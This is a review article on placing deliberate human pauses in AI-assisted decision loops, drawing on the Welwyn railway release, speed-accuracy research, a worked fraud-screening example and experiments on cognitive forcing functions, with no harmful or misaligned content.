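# Deliberate human pauses in AI-assisted decision loops: where to place them and what they do to error

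## Decision loops, pauses and the errors they are meant to prevent

A deliberate pause stops a process shared by people and a machine so that a person can think or check. Designers put such pauses into software that advises doctors, industrial controls and weapons, usually at the point where a computer has recommended or started something and a person must wait, look again or give permission before it takes effect. They hope that a little time will prevent some errors caused by haste and inattention. But events continue during the wait, so a pause can also do harm. The practice is older than computers, and a British railway device of the 1930s illustrates most of the difficulties.

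### The Welwyn winder

On the night of 15 June 1935, an express train travelling at about 65 miles an hour ran into the back of another at Welwyn Garden City. Fourteen people died and 29 went to hospital with serious injuries. British main lines then worked by "absolute block", which allowed only one train at a time into each section of line. Before sending a train forward, a signalman offered it by bell code to the next signal box, and the signalman there replied "line clear" if the section was empty. The Ministry of Transport's inquiry report (1935) found that the signalman at Welwyn Garden City, F. Howes, had accepted a second train while the first was still in the section.

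A human check had already failed that night. Crowe, the signalman at the previous box, thought it "rather smart" that Howes had reported the first train out of the section after only two minutes. He telephoned Howes to check, which he did perhaps once a year, and asked, "Is that out, Fred?" Howes, who later claimed he thought Crowe meant an earlier train, said yes, and Crowe cleared his signals. The inspecting officer considered Crowe experienced and entirely reliable. Crowe had paused because something looked wrong, but he got the wrong answer because his question did not name the train.

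The inspector recommended formal wording for such calls and an electrical lock, which railwaymen came to know as Welwyn control. Lymm Observatory's *LNER and BR(ER) block instruments*, a collector's account of the equipment, explains that once a signalman has sent "line clear", he cannot send it again until a train has occupied and then left a detector in the track at his home signal. If the railway cancels a train after a signalman has accepted it, nothing crosses the detector and the lock stays on. The signalman then needs a way to release it, and a careless release would recreate the conditions of the crash.

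The London and North Eastern Railway's solution was the winder, a small box with a handle. According to Lymm Observatory's *Welwyn release (manual time release)*, the signalman had to turn the handle for about two minutes to complete the reset. The Midland Railway's equivalents were a glass seal to break or a plunger that two signalmen had to work at the same time. The Science Museum Group's *welwyn control* entry says the winding was meant to give the signalman time to stop and think before making a mistake.

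Where the railway put this delay matters as much as the delay itself. The railway required it only for the rare override, not for ordinary trains. Howes had dealt with 21 trains in the 85 minutes before the crash, about 15 an hour. Two minutes of winding for each would have taken up half of every hour, and in the inspector's opinion Howes was not fit for the workload he had.

The choice of two minutes is harder to defend. In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) asked why winding the handle took two minutes rather than one or three, whether the longer winding time made a signalman more likely to read a newspaper as he turned it, and whether reading made him more likely to miss a danger. Their experiments with computer data entry suggest that the worry was fair. Short enforced waits encouraged people to check their input, while longer ones led online workers to switch to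 other tasks. A designer therefore has to decide where a pause goes, how long it lasts and what the person does during it.

People can also defeat a pause. In the original wiring, as Lymm Observatory's *circuit 1A* describes it, a signalman could wind the handle just far enough for a relay to click, leave it there, and carry on signalling with the lock permanently disabled. A 1952 note records the correction. Later signalling replaced the handle with a timer, which imposes as long a delay but requires no action from the signalman while it runs. On the control panel that Britain's Department of the Environment (DoE) described in connection with Lenton in 1971, for example, a route stays locked until the train has passed over it or a timed release has run out.

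### The six stages of a decision loop

A decision loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, classifying, recommending, approving, acting and reviewing. Take a bank that screens outgoing payments for fraud:

1. Sensing: the computer records the amount, the payee and the device that sent the order.
2. Classifying: a model compares the payment with past fraud and labels it suspicious.
3. Recommending: the screen proposes a block.
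4. Approving: an analyst accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. Acting: the bank blocks the payment.
6. Reviewing: staff find out the next day whether the customer had really sent it, and adjust the model.

The payment leaves within a few minutes unless somebody blocks it. Those minutes are the time available, or how long there is before it is too late to act. The time required is how long the analyst and the bank's systems need to decide and act. Every pause adds to the time required, but only some designs also add to the time available.

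The model of Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divides the cycle differently, into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the study of pauses, it helps to separate recommending from approving, since many pauses occur between the two. The stage at which a pause occurs also limits which errors it can correct. An analyst who pauses at the approval stage can catch a wrong label if she can see the payment behind it. If the computer misread the payee's name at the start and the screen shows her only the misread name, more time to think will not help. A pause at the reviewing stage comes too late for this payment but may improve the decision on the next.

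### Permission to act and power to stop

People who write about oversight often use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers a usable test: does the decision need the person's act to take effect? If the analyst must sign off before the bank blocks a payment, she is in the loop, however routine her sign-off has become. If the bank blocks payments by default and she may stop or change that decision, she is on the loop. If she then reviews a decision and leaves it alone, she has had no causal effect on it.

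When a reviewer who must approve each block is away, nothing gets blocked and fraud goes through, whereas a veto-holder's absence lets every block go ahead, including the mistaken ones. Inattention is also harder to detect under a veto. A careless approver leaves a record of very fast clicks, but a careless veto-holder's record looks the same as that of a careful colleague who found nothing to object to.

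Neither requiring a person to approve each case nor giving them a veto is always safer. Approving each case is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on automated software security, sets conditions for both. Approvers should see the evidence, its origin and its uncertainty, have enough time to decide, and form their own view before seeing the machine's recommendation. A veto is enough only for reversible actions with limited consequences, within bounds that a person set in advance, and someone should audit a sample afterwards.

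Practice seems to be moving from requiring human approval towards allowing a human veto. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described approval as today's default, and many expected to loosen it as confidence in the system grows. That confidence needs a better basis than a long run of approvals, which is weak evidence about the system if the approvers were rubber-stamping.

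AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, have brought the choice to ordinary users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents ask their own users for approval as they run, which blurs the line between user and overseer because the person who must be suspicious of the next step also wants the job finished. In the public collection of coding-agent loops that *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive or financial, or that reached live or outside systems. It recommends putting the checkpoint, a fixed point where a person must act before the loop continues, on the irreversible step. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University similarly propose mandatory checkpoints for military command at set thresholds of escalation.

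### Kinds of pause

Six designs recur in the research and in deployed systems. The durations and limits in the table are only illustrations.

| Pause | Where it sits | In the payment example | If the analyst does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before advice | Before the person sees the recommendation | The screen shows the payment for 20 seconds, then the proposed block | The advice appears anyway |
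| Lockout before confirmation | Between recommendation and approval | The "block" button stays grey for five seconds | The button turns active and waits for her |
| Effortful check | Between recommendation and approval | She must type the payee's name and a reason for the block | The loop stays where it is |
| Approval | At the approving stage | The bank blocks only if she agrees | The payment leaves |
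| Veto window | Between recommendation and action | The bank blocks after 60 seconds unless she objects | The bank blocks the payment |
| Automatic halt | At any stage, most often acting | The software stops blocking after 500 blocks in an hour | Blocking stays off until someone restores it |

An approval has no fixed length, and an analyst can give one in half a second, so a designer might put a lockout before it. The Firefox web browser, for example, makes users wait a moment before they can install an extension. Gould and colleagues contrast such waits with the "are you sure?" box, which people easily skip.

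The winder was in effect a hand-operated lockout. It took physical effort, but a signalman could finish winding without thinking about trains. An effortful check requires work on the case itself. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a design that makes people reason about a case before they can accept a recommendation. A wait before advice can serve as one if the analyst uses the 20 seconds to reach her own view. Unlike the other pauses, an automatic halt doesn't require anyone to notice a problem first. The system stops itself when a measurement crosses a limit, and a person then decides whether to restart it.

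### Kinds of error

Three errors concern the bank's actions. The bank can take a wrong action by blocking an honest payment, miss an action by letting a fraudulent payment through, or act too late, when the analyst makes the right decision but the money has already gone.

Two more errors concern how the person responds to the machine's recommendations. Overreliance is accepting a recommendation when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, uses the same definitions. Both terms describe what the person does, a point Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make about overreliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. An analyst who distrusts the software but accepts its bad proposal because the queue is long has still overrelied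 on it.

These two do not correspond one-to-one with the first three. Overreliance leads to a wrong action when the machine wrongly proposes a block, and to a missed action when it wrongly labels a fraud as harmless. A pause that appears only when the machine proposes a block cannot prevent the missed action.

How often an analyst agrees with the software is a poor measure of how well she catches its errors. Suppose the software is right in 90 cases out of 100. An analyst who accepts every recommendation is also right in 90 and looks competent, but her catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that she stops or corrects, is zero. Raees and Papangelis therefore look for the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. The evidence on this ability is limited because 20 of the 22 studies in their review tested novices.

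One common explanation of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves and to look less hard for evidence against it. Ibrahim and colleagues list it beside complacency and cognitive offloading, which means letting the machine do the thinking to save effort, and add that people short of time or attention tend to accept an output unchecked. This is partly reasonable, because when software is right 95 times in 100, checking finds no error 19 times in 20, and people learn to expect that. Expertise does not fully protect against the bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The European Union's AI Act expects human overseers to stay alert to the bias, but it is hard to make people alert by telling them to be. A pause relieves time pressure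 but may not change a person's trust in the machine, in which case they wait out the timer and then agree. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use even good automated advice, which leads to underreliance. A pause that prompts people to look for reasons to disagree may strengthen it.

### Why one error can fall while another rises

Some invented figures show the trade-off. The bank's software proposes to block 100 payments, of which 80 are frauds and 20 are honest. With no pause, the analyst accepts every proposal, and two frauds still go through before the block takes effect. With a two-minute lockout, she studies each case and correctly releases 12 of the honest payments. But she also wrongly releases three frauds, and the delay lets more of the stolen money leave before it can be blocked.

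| Error | No pause | Two-minute pause |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong action: honest payments blocked | 20 | 8 |
| Missed action: frauds she lets go | 0 | 3 |
| Late action: frauds blocked too late | 2 | 11 |
| All errors | 22 | 22 |

Her catch rate has risen from zero to 60%, but the bank makes the same number of errors as before. Whether the pause was worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a lost payment does five times the harm of a wrongly blocked one, total harm rises from 30 units to 78. If the blocked payments are wages, and a wrong block does five times the harm of a lost payment, total harm falls from 102 units to 54.

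The total also depends on the length of the pause and the analyst's attention. If 20 seconds were enough for ten of the 12 rescues, with the same three mistaken rejections, and made only three more blocks late, the total would drop to 18. If the analyst instead read her email for the full two minutes and then accepted everything, the 20 wrong blocks would remain, 11 frauds would still get away because of the delay, and the total would be 31.

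## When extra time lowers error: the trade-off between speed and accuracy

People who take longer to decide tend to make fewer mistakes, up to a point. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off and have studied it for more than a century, mostly with simple tasks that take a second or two. Their work offers a way to estimate how much a pause can improve a person's accuracy, and explains why a longer pause may not improve it further.

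### How accuracy grows with time

In 1911 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. Heitz (2014), in the review *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, credits him with first demonstrating that the accuracy of a choice varies with the time it takes. Henmon sorted the answers by speed afterwards, a method that can mislead about the effect of pauses. Hard cases take longer and also go wrong more often, so in some data the slow answers are less accurate. A bank might find more errors among its slow approvals than its fast ones, even though adding a pause could still reduce errors.

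Later experimenters controlled how long people took to respond. In the "response-signal" method, a person looks at something, waits for a tone, and then has a fraction of a second to answer. Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues (2014), in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, asked people to press a left or right key depending on which of two symbols appeared. They scored accuracy on a scale where zero means guessing. In one group the average score was 0.86 when the tone came 240 milliseconds after the symbol, 2.33 at 480 milliseconds, 2.88 at 960 and 2.90 at 1,440. Most of the improvement, 1.47 points, came from the first extra quarter of a second, and the last half-second added only 0.02.

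Wayne Wickelgren argued in 1977 that psychologists should measure this whole curve instead of one point on it. As *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* recounts, he expected a short delay during which people can only guess, then a steep rise, then a ceiling. The usual equation is:

accuracy(t) = A(1 − exp(−(t − d)/τ)) for t above d, and zero before that

- t is the time since the person first saw the case.
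- d is the delay before any useful information has reached the person.
- A is the ceiling, the best this person can do with this information, however long the wait.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) sets the pace of the rise, and a smaller τ means faster improvement.

Accuracy, measured here as performance above guessing, reaches about 63% of its ceiling τ seconds after d, as *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* notes in fitting the same curve. It reaches 86% after another τ and 95% after a third. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* (Baek and Park, 2023) adds 0.5 to the curve because it models the proportion of correct answers in a two-way choice, where guessing is right half the time.

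The equation also gives the value of a pause. If a person would have answered at time t (later than d) and a pause of s seconds holds them back, their accuracy rises by

A × exp(−(t − d)/τ) × (1 − exp(−s/τ))

The middle term is the share of the ceiling still left to gain when the pause begins, and the last term is the share of that gap the pause closes. Suppose an invented reviewer has a d of one second and a τ of two seconds. If she would have clicked after two seconds, a three-second pause raises her from 39% of her ceiling to 86%. If she would have clicked after nine seconds, the same pause raises her from 98% to just under 100%. A lockout of fixed length therefore helps people who were about to act too soon much more than people who were already careful.

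People also differ in τ. Heitz describes an experiment he ran with Randall Engle in which people with high and low working memory capacity named a letter flanked by distracting ones. The two groups seemed equally accurate when given enough time, but the low-capacity group took longer to reach that accuracy. Alcohol also makes accuracy rise more slowly, and more so at higher doses. A pause that suits a fresh, quick reviewer may therefore be too short for a tired one.

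The general shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the exact equation. Wickelgren wrote that nobody knew the correct mathematical form and that the exponential was only an example, and Ivanoff and colleagues repeat this warning. They suggest an S-shaped alternative because accuracy often rises slowly at first instead of abruptly at d. The time scale is another problem. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* reports fitting a similar curve to judgements about dots with time windows of 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. That is about the length of a short lockout, but no one in these experiments had to read a patient's record. A designer can reasonably expect the gains from extra time to level off, but has to measure how soon this happens on the real task.

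### Evidence accumulation

The leading explanation of the curve is that people collect evidence gradually and answer once they have enough. The mathematics comes from Alan Turing and Abraham Wald, who worked independently on how to decide with as few observations as possible. Wald's procedure suits a factory inspector deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods. Testing each item takes time, so she tests them one by one and stops as soon as the odds favour one verdict strongly enough.

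In a 1958 experiment that Heitz describes, G. M. Becker applied the idea to people. Participants turned over cards marked P or Q and had to work out which of several decks the cards came from. In one version, the choice might be between a deck with two Ps for every Q and a deck with equal numbers. A P is 4/3 times as likely from the first deck as from the second, so each P multiplies the odds in favour of the first deck by 4/3, and each Q multiplies them by 2/3. If the odds start even, four Ps in a row bring them to about 3 to 1, and eight bring them to about 10 to 1. Someone who stops at 3 to 1 will be wrong about one time in four, and someone who waits for 10 to 1 about one time in 11. Becker's participants behaved roughly as Wald's mathematics predicts.

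The odds at which a person stops are called the decision threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions slower but less prone to error. Neuroscientists have found something similar in monkeys' brains, where the activity of certain cells climbs while the animal deliberates and reaches a fixed level when it chooses. The match is imperfect, because when Heitz and Jeffrey Schall trained monkeys to favour speed, the level at the moment of choice rose, whereas under the standard model it should have fallen.

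Extra time lowers error only while the person is taking in new evidence or working through evidence they have seen but not yet used. Heitz raises the related concern that when a response signal comes late, people may be holding back an answer they have already chosen. A reviewer behind a lockout can do the same. If she needs little evidence to decide and had enough in the first second, the remaining seconds only delay her answer.

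A pause can stop a reflexive click, and it can also give a slower thinker time to finish. A theory from the 1960s held that people under pressure mix careful decisions with pure guesses rather than trading speed for accuracy gradually. If so, a pause would work only by stopping the guesses. In 1973 A. V. Reed ruled out fast guesses by letting people answer only on a signal, and their accuracy still rose with time. But when Richard Swensson gave people a very easy comparison under time pressure, they either guessed or decided carefully, with little in between. On an easy, repetitive approval screen, stopping the click is therefore probably most of the benefit.

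Designers can try to change how much evidence people require before deciding, as well as how much time they have. Paul Fitts did this in 1966 with points. When he wanted speed, he deducted half a point for a correct but slow answer and a tenth of a point for a wrong but fast one. When he wanted accuracy, he swapped the two penalties, and people slowed down and made fewer mistakes without any spoken instruction. Designers can also lengthen the gap between cases, which leaves time for fewer decisions in total and so makes each one worth more care. In experiments, people do become slower and more accurate when the gap is longer, though some never adjust. Giving people clearer evidence can work better than either method, because it often makes them faster and more accurate at once.

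### The condition for a pause to pay

Standage, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, point out that accurate decisions are ineffective if they take too long. For a reviewer who checks a machine's recommendations, a pause pays when

errors averted × cost of a wrong action > added late actions × cost of a late action + added wrong rejections × cost of a wrong rejection

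All three counts refer to the same number of decisions, say 100. The errors averted are the share of wrong recommendations multiplied by the rise in the catch rate. A wrong rejection is a case of underreliance. The condition leaves out the reviewer's wages and any queue that forms behind the paused case.

In an invented example, a machine is wrong in 5% of its recommendations, and a three-second pause raises the share of these errors that the reviewer catches from 40% to 60%. In 100 decisions, she then catches three of the five wrong recommendations instead of two, so the pause prevents one error. Suppose each second of delay adds a 0.1% chance of missing the deadline. Three seconds then add 0.3 late actions per 100 decisions. If we ignore wrong rejections, the pause reduces total harm unless a late action is more than about 3.3 times (1/0.3) as harmful as a wrong one.

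If the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and nothing else changes, the same improvement in the reviewer averts only 0.2 errors per 100 decisions, while the delay still adds 0.3 late actions. The pause then does more harm than good even if a late action is only as harmful as a wrong one, and the break-even ratio falls to about 0.67. If a late action is twice as harmful as a wrong one, the pause reduces total harm at an error rate of 5%, makes no difference at 3% and increases harm at 1%. A pause that helped when a system was new can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if the reviewer and the deadline stay the same.

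Wrong rejections can matter more than either figure suggests because correct recommendations are so common. The original example has 95 of them for every five wrong ones. If the pause leads the reviewer to reject just one more of those 95, and a wrong rejection does as much harm as a wrong action, the whole gain disappears, even before counting late actions. A 20-percentage-point improvement in the catch rate is then offset by a rise of about one percentage point in the share of correct recommendations rejected. A trial that reports only the catch rate can therefore make a harmful pause look successful.

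The condition can also help set the length of a pause. Assume, again for illustration, that the catch rate rises with pause length along a curve like Wickelgren's, from 40% with no pause towards a ceiling of 72%, with a τ of three seconds. The error rate is 5%, a late action does twice as much harm as a wrong one, and the pause adds no wrong rejections. The last column is in units of one wrong action.

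| Length of pause | Errors averted per 100 decisions | Added late actions per 100 | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 second | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 seconds | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.41 |
| 6 seconds | 1.38 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 10 seconds | 1.54 | 1.0 | −0.46 |

The best pause is about three seconds. Beyond that, each extra moment of delay does more harm than it prevents. A pause longer than about seven seconds is worse than no pause, even though the reviewer is still catching slightly more errors. Real deadlines are often more abrupt. Delay may do almost no harm while the time available comfortably exceeds the time required, and then a great deal once it doesn't. The designer then mostly needs to know how much spare time there is.

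### When the reviewer cannot know better

The ceiling A depends on what the reviewer can see. If three of the five wrong recommendations in every 100 can be recognized only from facts that her screen doesn't show, she cannot catch more than 40% of the errors except by luck, and a longer pause only makes more actions late.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, uses this point to argue against last-minute human overrides. He imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and that soldiers then see one. If the cues that would guide a soldier's judgement are regular enough to be useful, he argues, engineers could build them into the machine's model. If they aren't, a stressed person is unlikely to do better. He concludes that an operator under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, cannot reliably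 correct its individual decisions. His article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements, but the reasoning fits the curve. It also depends heavily on the operator having no more information than the system. A soldier who can radio someone who has seen inside the van has more, and a pause long enough for that call could change the decision.

The problem is less obvious when a reviewer uses the same source as the machine, because she may feel that she is learning something. In the card game, someone who looks at the same P four times and counts it each time will believe the odds are about 3 to 1, when they are still 4 to 3. The same happens when an analyst "confirms" a machine's classification by studying the sensor image the machine used. This check has some value because she may notice that the machine misread the image, but it cannot show her that the image itself is misleading. Crowe's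 check at Welwyn also relied on the original source, because Crowe asked Howes about Howes's own report.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

Even a reviewer with good information and plenty of time may have little reason to use them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a paper first circulated in 2025, offer a simple model of why. A person sees a machine's answer and either accepts it or works out the case alone. A correct decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and working it out costs effort λ, which covers both time and mental strain. Let P_AI be the chance that the machine is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right unaided. The average payoffs are:

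- Accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β
- Working it out: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good for the person when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Without the last term, which accounts for effort, people would accept the machine's advice whenever it was at least as accurate as they were. Effort lowers the accuracy they require. Suppose a right answer earns five points, a wrong one loses five, and doing the work takes away one. The required accuracy then falls by 10 percentage points, so someone who would be right 85% of the time does best by accepting advice that is right 75% of the time. Her employer gets ten more errors per 100 cases than if she had done the work, even though she judged the machine's accuracy perfectly and acted sensibly. The gap shrinks as the reward and penalty grow, provided that they fall on her, and it disappears only when checking takes no effort.

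In the model, part of λ is the time that a reviewer could have spent on the next case. A lockout removes that option, so checking during the wait takes only mental effort. If time accounts for 0.6 of the one point in the example, the bar drops by four percentage points instead of ten. But if she can switch to other work during the wait, as Gould and colleagues' online workers did, checking still takes time away from that work.

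Holstein and colleagues tested incentives, not pauses, on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each screen showed the machine's answer and its confidence, and participants could accept that answer or classify the photograph themselves. One group earned a fixed sum for each correct answer. A second group earned half as much, plus a bonus for each photograph they chose to classify themselves and got right. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only on photographs where the machine's confidence was low.

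With no bonus, people accepted the machine's answer without trying the case 50.5% of the time. That fell to 13.0% with the bonus on every photograph and 19.9% with the targeted one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% respectively. The targeted bonus helped most on photographs that suited people better than the machine, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The accuracy results need caution because the overall differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would not normally be statistically significant with 60 people in a group, and the paper's very small p-values come from a weighted test. The fall in acceptance is large enough that this doubt doesn't affect it.

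More effort also had drawbacks. Where the machine was more accurate than people, acceptance of its answers fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with the general bonus and 52.3% with the targeted one, which the researchers call underreliance. Accuracy on those photographs still rose, perhaps because many people chose "solve" and then entered the machine's answer anyway. They did this 45.4% of the time with the general bonus and 17.3% with no bonus, and some participants said they did it for the money. An employer who rewards reviewers for every check they record might well see the same behavior. The targeted bonus reduced the copying to 31.8%, but people finished fewer photographs and reported more mental strain. It also relies on the machine's confidence being a good guide to its mistakes, so it gives people no reason to look harder at wrong answers given with high confidence.

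## Pauses before a person sees the AI's advice

Designers can encourage people to work a case out themselves, rather than copy the AI's answer, by withholding its advice for a fixed time or until they have given their own answer. In several experiments, this reduced overreliance. It is less certain that it improves decisions overall, or that the delay itself matters rather than the thinking people do during it.

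### How a first answer exposes disagreement

People who see a suggestion first tend to start from it and adjust, and they often stop adjusting too early. Psychologists call this anchoring. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, argue that AI recommendations work as anchors, especially when people are short of time. Asking for the person's own answer first avoids this. At the bank, the steps would be:

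1. The screen shows the analyst the payment without the software's label.
2. She marks it as honest or fraudulent.
3. The screen shows the software's proposal.
4. If the two answers differ, she looks again and makes a final decision.

If she had seen the proposal first, she might never have found out that she disagreed with it. With only two possible answers, she disagrees with a wrong proposal whenever her own answer is right, so the share of the software's errors that her first answer exposes equals her accuracy on those cases.

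Exposing an error doesn't correct it, though. Suppose the software is right in 95 cases out of 100, the analyst alone would be right in 85, and their mistakes are unrelated. Her first answer then conflicts with about four of the five wrong proposals and about 14 of the 95 right ones, so the software is right in about 77% of their disagreements. If she always switches to the software's answer, she is right in 95 cases, the same as if she had simply accepted its advice. To do better, she must settle more than 77% of the disagreements correctly when she reconsiders.

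She may not consider the advice fairly at that point. Swaroop and colleagues cite evidence that experts who have already put time and effort into their own answer may pay less attention to a later recommendation.

### The meal experiment

Doctors used cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before AI researchers did. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought them into the study of AI advice. The 199 participants, online workers in the United States, looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In a quarter of the photographs, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

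Each participant met two conditions, in separate blocks of questions. In one condition there was no AI. In two others the suggestion appeared at once, with or without a note of the AI's confidence. The researchers compared these with three cognitive forcing functions:

- **Wait:** the message "AI is processing the image" stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **Update:** participants answered unaided, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
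- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it in 64% of their choices of which ingredient to remove, compared with 48% for people using the three forcing designs combined. Correct choices rose from 8% to 27% with the designs. People with no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so the designs reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy from the bad advice. On the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be chance.

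The designs did not make people more accurate overall. They chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing design and 56% with immediate advice. The gain of 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised the total by nearly five points. By rough arithmetic, people must therefore have done worse where the AI was right, choosing correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72%. This inference relies on rounded averages, and the difference may be partly noise, but it would be expected if the designs led people to reject good advice as well as bad.

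None of these figures is for the 30-second wait alone. The three designs did not differ significantly, but only about 44 people saw each one, with three wrong suggestions per person, which is too little data to show that the designs worked equally well. The designs were also quite different. The update design required an answer, the 30-second design only made people wait, and the on-demand design may not have delayed people who clicked straight away. The experiment is good evidence that the designs as a group reduced overreliance in one part of the task, but weak evidence that a timer alone would.

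### Who gained, and who minded

Participants in the study described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* rated the forcing designs only slightly lower than immediate advice. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with immediate advice, and trust averaged 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the forcing designs more complex. The article says participants disliked the interventions, but the evidence for this is mainly a correlation, in which people did best against wrong advice in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

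Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. Overreliance in choosing the ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the drop among low scorers was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the designs mostly helped people who already like to think, and might widen the gap between them and everyone else.

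That conclusion needs some care because both groups improved significantly at choosing the correct ingredient when the advice was wrong, high scorers by 21 points and low scorers by 17. The difference between the groups was clearer on the full decision, where high scorers improved from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to 6%. Yet high scorers liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while low scorers rated the two similarly.

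Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in the *Communications of the ACM* article, expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate this kind of friction more than consumers, who tend to abandon software that takes effort to use. That is plausible, but the meal experiment can't confirm it, because its participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes and nothing serious depended on their answers.

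### What people read into a wait

The idea for the 30-second wait came from Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. They argued that software makers value fast responses because they suit a word processor, but that slowness might be better when an algorithm helps someone decide whether to consider a prisoner for parole, for example. Earlier work had treated slowness as an aid to reflection without showing that the wait helped people. Park and colleagues claim in their title that it helps people assess the algorithm's accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues cite the work as evidence that merely delaying a recommendation can improve outcomes. They attribute this to people forming a hypothesis while they wait, then checking whether the AI's explanation supports it.

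A wait can also change people's opinion of the AI without making them think about the case. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust*, found that people treat effort as a sign of quality in human predictions but not in algorithmic ones, because they think prediction is easy for algorithms. According to the summary of this study in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people judge slow algorithmic predictions as less accurate and rely on them less. A 30-second wait might therefore reduce overreliance simply by making the AI seem less accurate, in which case people would also reject more of its good advice.

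With chatbots the effect seems to be the opposite. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, asked 240 people to complete three short tasks, such as writing a slogan or advising a friend on a change of career, with help from the same large language model (LLM), GPT-4o. The model began each reply after two, nine or 20 seconds, depending on the group. People rated the replies less thoughtful when they arrived after two seconds (5.76 out of seven) than after nine (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Neither ratings of trustworthiness nor the number of prompts people wrote differed significantly.

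Few of them seem to have used the time to think. Of the 140 who noticed a delay and described how it affected them, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five mentioned doing anything useful, such as rereading the instructions or planning the next question, and all five had waited nine seconds. Others may have been thinking without mentioning it, and the tasks had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether waiting reduced errors. But it suggests a risk in disguising a pause as processing time, as the message in the meal experiment did. People who believe the machine is thinking hard may see less need to think hard themselves.

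### Answering first when time is short

Answering without the AI's help takes time, which matters most under a deadline. Swaroop and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed symptoms and rules, and participants had to find the medicine that addressed the most symptoms. A second-best medicine earned half a point. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have scored 70% by itself.

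In the main experiment, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw the AI's advice immediately, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. Half of the participants saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, with 20 more seconds to reconsider an answer after the advice. When the time ran out, the numbers turned red but the puzzle stayed on screen. Overreliance here includes accepting a second-best recommendation.

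| | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No timer, advice first | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| No timer, answer first | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| Timer, advice first | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| Timer, answer first | 55 | 44% | 76% |

Without timers, whether people answered before or after seeing the advice made no significant difference on any measure. With timers, people who saw the advice first overrelied on it much more. Asking for an answer first reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points and added 14 seconds per puzzle. Scores still differed by only two points, which was not significant. One reason is that only about 40% of the puzzles had wrong or second-best advice, so the fall in overreliance affected about six answers in 100, and some of those presumably became different mistakes.

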